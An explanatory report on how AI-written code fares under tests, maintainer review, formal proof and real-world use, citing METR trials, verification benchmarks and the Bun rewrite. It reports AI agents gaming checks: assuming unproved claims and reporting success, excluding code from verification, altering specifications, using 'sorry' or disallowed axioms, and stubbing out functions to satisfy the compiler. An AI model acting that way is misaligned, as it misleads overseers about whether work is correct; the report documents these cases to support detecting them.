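- A judge reports during the contest whether a submission passed. At AtCoder a wrong attempt adds only five minutes to a time that matters for breaking ties, whereas in ordinary work the first sign of an error may be a customer's complaint.
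- Nobody has to read or change the program after the contest.

The rules also limit hours and submissions but not computing power, so an AI system can pursue many solutions at once while a student works on one. The results are still real, but equal time does not mean equal resources. The judges also rely on tests, so an accepted program may still contain an error that they did not look for.

### When maintainers read the code

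To be accepted into an open-source project, a change must pass both the tests and a maintainer's review. METR has done two studies of how AI-written changes fare in review.

The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 18 tasks from two large projects. Each had taken the projects' human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. One task was to write a function that splits text without breaking up an emoji stored as several characters. Claude's changes passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged none fit to merge without further work.

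| Problem found | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The changes that passed look much like those that failed, except in the first row. The hidden tests separated working code from broken code fairly well but gave almost no information about anything else, although four changes are too few for a firm conclusion. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing change up to standard. The same tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work was still useful. The two projects also have unusually high standards, most of which a private script would not need to meet.

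In METR's second, larger study, published in March 2026, four actual maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged, without knowing which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a good part of any rejection rate reflects the reviewer's taste or mood. METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68.

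Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks fell from about 50 minutes to about 8.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. But some rejected changes broke other parts of the program or did not resolve the issue, and the tests had missed these correctness failures. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code did not do what it was supposed to. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

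The maintainers rarely found the tests too harsh. METR showed them a small, non-random sample of changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and they thought the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI looked only at the tasks that were hardest for its model, and a change can be wrong even if the test it failed was unfair.

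These rejection rates do not show that people program better. The AI models had one attempt each and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas human programmers usually revise a change several times before it is merged. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study was a year old by the autumn of 2026.

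The study provides less evidence about the trend than about the level. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at the maintainers' scores alone and questions whether they rise at all, but five models are too few to settle the question.

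One answer is to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Cognition, a company that sells an AI programming agent, did this with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the benchmark combines tests with written criteria for style, scope and test quality. The written criteria bring back some of the subjectivity that tests were meant to remove, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, so independent checks would be useful.

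### How much a passed test suite proves

Suppose a program gives a wrong result on a fraction *q* of the inputs it will meet, and the tests are a random sample of those inputs. The program passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. A program that fails on one input in ten has a 43% chance of passing eight tests, which is about as many as HumanEval has per task. It has practically no chance of passing 600 tests, as in HumanEval+. But a program that fails on one input in a thousand still passes all 600 about 55% of the time.

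Large test suites can show that a program is usually right, which is enough for many purposes, but they will almost certainly miss an error as rare as the one in Java's binary search.

The calculation also relies on the tests resembling the inputs the program will later receive. People who write tests overlook some cases, and attackers search for those cases. Training weakens the evidence further, because developers reward models for writing programs that pass tests, and METR warns that this may improve models' test results more than their usefulness. A test suite that a system has not trained on, and whose answers it cannot look up, is better evidence than a much larger one that it has trained on.

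Tests, like formal specifications, also carry over any misunderstanding their authors had of the request.

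## How AI-written programs fare when judged by mathematical proof

A proof can rule out rare errors that even a large test suite misses, but it requires a formal specification. In most experiments, researchers give the AI system this specification and ask only for a program and a proof. These experiments test whether software can write a correct program, in the strict sense, once someone has stated exactly what it must do. They don't test whether software can write the specification, which Brooks considered the hardest part.

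### A small function and its proof

The following method, in the language Dafny, finds the position of a largest entry in an array (a numbered row of values).

```
method MaxIndex(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
{
  i := 0;
  var j := 1;
  while j < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i < j <= a.Length
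    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < j ==> a[k] <= a[i]
  {
    if a[j] > a[i] { i := j; }
    j := j + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the input to arrays with at least one entry. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which must be true when the method finishes. Here, *i* must be a position in the array, and no entry may be larger than the one at *i*. The precondition and postcondition together form the specification. The `invariant` lines are the loop invariant, which is used only in the proof.

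Dafny does not run the method. It works out a list of claims that the proof needs and passes them to Z3, a solver, which searches for values that would make a claim false. There are three main claims:

- The invariant is true before the first repetition. At that point *j* is 1, so the invariant covers only the first entry, which exists because of the precondition.
- Each repetition keeps the invariant true. If the entry at *j* beats the one at *i*, it also beats everything before it, so *i* moves to *j*.
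- The postcondition is true when the loop ends. By then *j* equals the length of the array, so the invariant covers every entry.

Dafny also checks that the method never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. If Z3 proves that no values break any of the claims, Dafny accepts the method for arrays of every length.

If the programmer deletes the precondition, Dafny rejects the method, because the first claim fails for an empty array. It also rejects the method if the second `invariant` line is missing, even though the program is still correct. A rejection can therefore mean a wrong program or just an incomplete proof.

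Other tools, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, are proof assistants. The author writes out the steps of the proof, or commands that generate them, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. This usually takes more work than using a solver, but it can prove statements that a solver fails to prove.

### What proof has cost people

The best human work in this field took specialists years. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. CompCert is a compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. Its proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

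A team at the University of Utah later tested how well CompCert's proof protected against errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr described Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 new errors, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program. CompCert's mistranslations came from a part that the proof did not cover. After its developers dealt with those, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more.

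Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs to this standard, so an AI system that falls short of seL4 may still write them better than almost every professional programmer.

### Programs and proofs for a given specification

In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) rewrote HumanEval's short functions with formal specifications for three verifiers: Dafny, Nagini (for Python) and Verus (for Rust). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write both the program and its proof. It could revise its answer up to five times using the verifier's error messages, and a task counted as solved if any of five such runs succeeded. An automatic check ensured that the model had not changed the specification.

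In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled a much larger collection of 12,504 specifications. "Vericoding" is their name for generating verified code from a formal specification. Typical tasks need fewer than 100 lines. For most tasks, they gave nine models five attempts, again with error messages between attempts. Their headline success rates of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so the best single models did noticeably worse.

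| Experiment | Dafny | Nagini | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shefer and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, any of five runs | 86% | 63% | 36% | not tested |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | not tested | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82% | not tested | 44% | 27% |

The two experiments used different tasks, so the table does not show that the newer models were worse. The differences between languages are more informative. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that one reason for the lower Verus scores is that Verus requires a proof that machine integers do not overflow, whereas Dafny's integers, like those in Bentley's proof of binary search, have no upper limit. For Lean, they suspect that models have trained mainly on mathematics, and note that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly,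 whereas the models saw it only five times.

To rule out cheating, Bursuc and colleagues blocked changes to the specification and searched each answer for known ways of switching off the checker. They also read a sample of the successful answers, in which about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. In those cases the proof was valid, but it proved something other than what the original task required.

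Models improved quickly at the easier task of proving existing programs correct. On a set of 782 Dafny programs, the best result from a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% the next year, with Claude Opus 4.1. The paper reports a rise to 96%, but that figure again combines several models.

In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues tested models on parts of programs rather than whole ones. They took 15 Java methods with loops and branches already in place and left 57 gaps for models to fill with assignments or calls to other methods. Each gap had its own precondition and postcondition, and the verifier KeY checked the result. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 78.95% of its attempts verified. The study's top figure of 80.70% includes ten more attempts that KeY could not verify but the researchers judged correct. The models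 returned only Java statements, so they could not rewrite the specifications, although the researchers concede that some specifications may have been too weak.

Each model tried to fill every gap ten times, and for most gaps it either succeeded every time or failed every time. Repeating the same prompt would therefore help much less than if the attempts were independent. Many failures were empty answers rather than wrong programs, including 124 of GPT-5.5's 186 failures.

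Newer models can solve nearly all the tasks in some collections of this kind. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), AI agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 software-verification tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved all of them at its higher effort setting. Results also depended heavily on the agent program used to run the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 100 tasks with one program and 67 with another.

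### Passing the checker without proving anything

Claude Opus 5's score drops from 100 to 89 when proofs that rely on disallowed axioms don't count. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so an agent that cannot prove something can assume it instead. Every verifier has similar loopholes. In Dafny, `assume(false)` makes any program pass, because everything follows from a false statement. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof.

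AI agents can report success without proving their programs correct. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes an agent that could not prove some claims about a cryptographic program, told the verifier to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp wrote a rule against this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. Banning such exclusions outright was impractical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

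A careful experiment therefore needs a check beyond the verifier. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) counts a task as solved only after an independent review that compares the final theorem word for word with the original and has Lean list every axiom the proof depends on.

A proof can also establish very little even when the model isn't cheating. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system that writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval's tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked that they were well formed and would finish, but not that they computed the right answer. The model was following its instructions, which came from the original system and included an example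 without a postcondition. A success rate for "verified" programs means little unless the researchers also report what was proved.

### Whole repositories and real bug reports

Proving a large program correct is harder than proving the same number of separate functions, because a change in one file can invalidate proofs in others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 43 tasks built from real software projects, including blockchain protocols and distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once). Each task is a Lean project with several modules, and together they have 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. The best of four model configurations solved 27 projects. All four failed on ten projects, even when the agents received a finished program and only had to write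 the proofs.

Freedom to choose the program helped agents on easier projects, where they replaced an awkward algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. On harder projects, their rewrites broke proofs elsewhere. The agents also tended to prove each specification separately, without first proving lemmas (intermediate results) they could reuse.

Ye and colleagues guarded against cheating by copying only the permitted parts of each answer into a fresh version of the project and rejecting unapproved axioms. An agent could also submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied program was wrong. Such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed while building the benchmark.

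Specifications are much harder to get for ordinary repairs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used AI to write a specification for each of the 500 bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified. They kept a specification only if a formal version of the human repair met it and the old code did not. Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted the tasks under several conditions.

| What Claude Opus 4.8 had to work with | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
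|---|---|
| The report alone | 85.0% |
| The report, a verifier and a specification it had to write itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The report, a verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| The report and a correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three verifiers. When Ma and colleagues also required a proof, and required the proved program to agree with the submitted Python code, the results with the correct formal specification fell only slightly, to 93.6–95.0%. Writing the program and the proof was evidently not the main difficulty. In a separate trial, only 56% of the specifications the model wrote itself passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

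The ten-point gain from a correct specification is weaker evidence for proof because most of it probably came from extra information, since the English version raised the test score at least as much. The AI wrote the specifications with access to the human repair and the hidden tests, and it made each one strict enough that any program meeting it should pass those tests. If a test required something the report left out, which OpenAI found to be common in the hardest of these tasks, the specification had to supply it.

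Ma and colleagues provide better evidence for the value of proof. They used a language model to search for inputs on which the repairs written from the report alone behaved differently from the human repairs. It found such inputs for nearly a third of the repairs that had passed every test, although a difference from the human repair is not always an error.

In some projects, an existing program can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents sped up code from 17 repositories that had already been translated into Lean. They produced 92 rewrites and proved that each did the same thing as the version it replaced. Such a proof also means that any error in the old version remains in the new one.

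### Will proof become routine?

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argues that for most software, errors have been expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. AI can make those proofs much cheaper. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, so the mistake does little harm. AI also increases the need for proof by producing more code than people want to review. He hopes that programmers will eventually ignore the generated code, much as they now ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

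Several specialists report that AI saves them a lot of time on proofs. A developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, describes in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of the compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. However, the model could copy the earlier proof's method, and the developer stepped in when it got stuck.

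Philipp's agents produced tens of thousands of lines of security software in the SPARK language. For one encryption program, he spent about six hours supervising the agents, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a similar program and proof. He puts the overall saving at 20 to 40 times but calls this single comparison only illustrative. Most of the proofs also cover much less than seL4's. They show that the software has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, but only a few components are proved to compute the right result.

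Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, is less enthusiastic. He has a doctorate in the field, and he tried to build a small SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, by writing almost nothing except specifications and leaving the rest to an AI agent. This was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing only the program, without a proof. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and he got it wrong at first. The agent changed his specifications and assumed lemmas that it was supposed to prove. It once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. It also wrote slow code, which the specification did not forbid, so he still had to read the code.

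These reports are compatible because they use different baselines. AI has greatly reduced the work of producing a program with a proof, but Spiwack's evidence suggests that it still takes more work than producing one without. The extra work is easy to justify for encryption software but hard to justify for a company's holiday calendar. Kleppmann's prediction requires this gap to close too, and the gap now consists largely of writing specifications and watching the agent, which better proof-writing alone will not eliminate. The reports also come from experts who could recognise a weakened theorem, which a typical programmer might miss.

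### How a proved program can still be wrong

The specification may not capture what people need. One of Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. The software had to combine four pieces of data in a fixed order to produce each encryption key, but the agent swapped two of them. The proof was still valid because it covered only run-time errors. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independently written version, the connection appeared to succeed, but the first encrypted message failed.

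More ambitious specifications have the same weakness. Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, in which every proof must refer to a definition in a separate specification. Even so, 11% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 15% on another. Some of those tests may be faulty, but most of the failures are more likely due to errors in the specifications.

The code around the proved part may also be wrong, and an error in a single line can be enough to make the output wrong. Csmith found six wrong translations in CompCert's front end, which reads the C program and had no proof at that time. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify programs that check other programs' proofs. In one early version, the checking was proved but the code that printed the verdict was not. When Philipp swapped the two verdicts to test the safeguards,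 the altered program still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

A proof also relies on a description of the machine. Bentley's binary search failed because the machine's integers are limited to 32 bits. CompCert once had a similar problem, when its description of one processor omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so it produced instructions that the processor did not have. Other omissions are harder to notice. An encryption program can compute the right result and still reveal its key through small differences in running time, which a proof about results does not cover. Unless the compiler is also verified, as CompCert largely is, a proof about the source code does not guarantee that the machine code is correct.

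Finally, the checking tools contain errors. Philipp found that four solvers, including Z3, sometimes reported that no counterexample existed when one did, which would let a verifier accept a false claim. His remedy is to make the solver write out its reasoning in small steps, which a much simpler verified program then checks. His agents built this for Verus and applied it to all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to Z3 for 20 software packages. Every answer passed. A person still had to read the specifications and decide whether they were correct.

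## What happens to AI-written code in real software work

A benchmark tests a program when an AI system finishes it, but users judge software over years, by the errors they run into and how quickly programmers can fix them. Software written by people has plenty of errors too, so AI has to be compared with an imperfect standard.

### How many errors people leave behind

The usual measure is defect density, the number of known errors per thousand lines of code. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year, without help from language models. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig and more than 22 million downloads a month. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the last Zig version had 128 errors that the next version fixed, or about 0.24 per thousand lines. Some crashed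 the program, and others only printed help text in the wrong colour.

The real number must be higher, because 128 counts only the errors that people found and fixed in one release. How many errors people find depends on how hard they look, as the University of Utah team's random tests of C compilers showed. Software built for safety-critical uses can have far fewer errors. The proved parts of CompCert passed the same tests, but hardly any commercial project could afford such a proof.

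Defect density, the number of errors per line of code, is also a poor measure, especially for comparing AI with people. Suppose a person solves a problem in 100 lines with one error, and an AI system solves it in 300 lines with two. The AI system's program has a defect density one third lower but twice as many errors.

Most field research therefore compares the same developers with and without AI instead of counting errors per line. It measures how long they take, how much work they finish and how often they have to undo it.

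### METR's two trials

The best-known randomized trial found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time, which is a good reason to distrust people's reports of how much faster AI makes them.

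METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial suggests a speedup, but both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI.

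Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time overall. If she keeps three of the five suitable tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only about 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Working time had become hard to measure because some developers started an AI agent on one task and did something unrelated while they waited. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. An estimate of about 20% comes from assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

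The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 is probably out of date, but METR has no reliable figure to replace it. Neither trial provides much evidence about correctness. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work, including how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

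AI may not have caused the whole increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. About 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave average adoption effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

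The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first result, since the developers in that study also worked on mature projects.

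The effect on quality is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and his colleagues call that a slight drift, but it means the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, while total output per developer rose to 1.8 times its earlier level on the same estimate.

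Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than the total. The company's records do not show whether they repaired old errors or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage. The study covers 28 months, whereas the error in Java's binary search took about nine years to be found.

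People also looked at the code less. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If nobody reads a change closely, fewer of its errors will lead to a revert, so the flat revert rate is weaker evidence than it would have been two years earlier.

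*On Autopilot* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone except their author. Contributors with little stake in a project got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Other comparisons of AI-written and human code have had mixed results. He and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written code added technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and in which programmers had to change agent-written code more often. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI found it no harder to maintain.

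AI was unusually likely to succeed at this company, which had many new repositories and no limit on spending. Its spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. So He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### More code, fewer releases

Many pull requests never become something a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, through three generations of AI tools. Developers using tools that complete a line as they type made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes) than similar developers without AI. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer raised the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own raised it to 180%.

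The increase was smaller at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that releasing software still requires. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all, and a very large one would make them interchangeable. Economists often describe such a case with a formula like this, in which *A* is AI's contribution, *H* is the human one, and both start at 1:

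*Y* = (½ *A*^(−3) + ½ *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. If *H* stays at 1, output *Y* rises by 24% when *A* rises to 2.8, and by only 26% even if *A* becomes infinite. With an elasticity this low, better coding tools soon stop helping unless people also get faster at the rest of the job, or AI takes over that work too.

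The same researchers looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have only so many hours to spend on apps, so a good new one mostly takes users from an old one. Either way, we can't tell from a count of releases whether the programs are correct.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Correctness can be examined more closely in the case of Bun, because its developers could compare the new program with the old one. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust.

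He wanted to get rid of memory errors. A Zig programmer has to write code to release each piece of memory the program no longer needs. Forgetting to do so makes the program use more and more memory, and releasing the same piece twice can crash it. Rust releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse it. For this one kind of error, the compiler does much the same job as a formal verifier.

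Sumner first discussed the rewrite with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Another set of agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he ran the agents on all 1,448, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days, though none of it worked yet.

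Three kinds of checking turned the draft into a usable program:

- Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, they noticed that the program would release some memory while another component was still using it. That code had compiled without complaint.
- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through in parallel. At first, some agents replaced the offending functions with empty ones, which compile perfectly and do nothing. Sumner changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject such workarounds.
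- Bun's existing test suite is written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, 11 days after starting, once every test passed on all six supported platforms. He had confirmed that the tests were actually running and had read much, but not all, of the million lines of added code alongside the original. At list prices, the AI cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

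By 8 July, he knew of 19 errors that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one Zig line checked a condition and added a file to a list. Its Rust counterpart worked in the developers' debugging version but disappeared from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added to the list in the users' version, and a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects.

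Another error resembles the one in binary search. An agent temporarily set a storage limit to 64, down from 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase would replace the value, but none did. The change cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which is plenty for a test but too few for some real projects.

The counts of 19 new errors and 128 old ones are not comparable, because users had years to find errors in the Zig version but only eight weeks with the Rust version, which was still a preview. Some of the 128 repairs also came from work done after the translation. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's usual protection against memory errors is incomplete. Sumner counted the errors himself, and he works for the company that sells the AI system.

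There is some outside evidence that the new version works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used it since June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. Claude Code's many users would probably have noticed if the translation were badly broken.

The translation was also unusually well specified. The old program defined what the new one should do in nearly every situation, and its developers had already built a huge test suite. Sumner, who knew the program better than anyone, spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. The case shows that an expert using AI can finish in under two weeks what would take a small team a year when the correct behaviour is already known, but most software projects start without that knowledge.

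### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do alone in real work, and that the gap is growing. The job that would have taken three engineers a year seems to show almost the opposite, that AI is far beyond tasks of a few hours.

Naam starts from METR's time horizons at 80% success, which reach four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. He extends them to later models using a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. He then compares these estimates with data from AI companies on how their own staff use AI. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.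 The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. By the same comparison, the forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

The OpenAI data come from the company's own reports. One of these, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own.

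| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Writing that code is closer to ordinary programming.

These percentages allow a rough check of Naam's argument. Time horizons come from a curve of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Fitting such a curve to the two October figures gives 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's number, although he also adjusted for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The March figures give 50% success at about 50 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes.

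In seven months, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6. That is a doubling every five months, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found about the same rate. Both results are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% result is especially uncertain because that horizon is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the claim that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest seems to depend on requiring 80% success.

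The difference in level is harder to explain away. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were at about a fifth of the 12-hour estimate.

Part of the gap may arise because the time estimates are based on programmers with different expertise. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own expert researchers, correcting for the full tenfold difference would shrink Naam's gaps to factors of about three and four. At one doubling every five months, AI would close the remaining gaps in less than a year. Naam responds that the doublings at 80% success are coming much more slowly.

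Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. These changes could make progress look faster than it was if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent, or slower if they hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

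Lee gives a reason to expect a gap even after all these corrections. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while work tasks depend on other tasks and people, and colleagues may disagree about whether a result is good.

METR's latest measurements support this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

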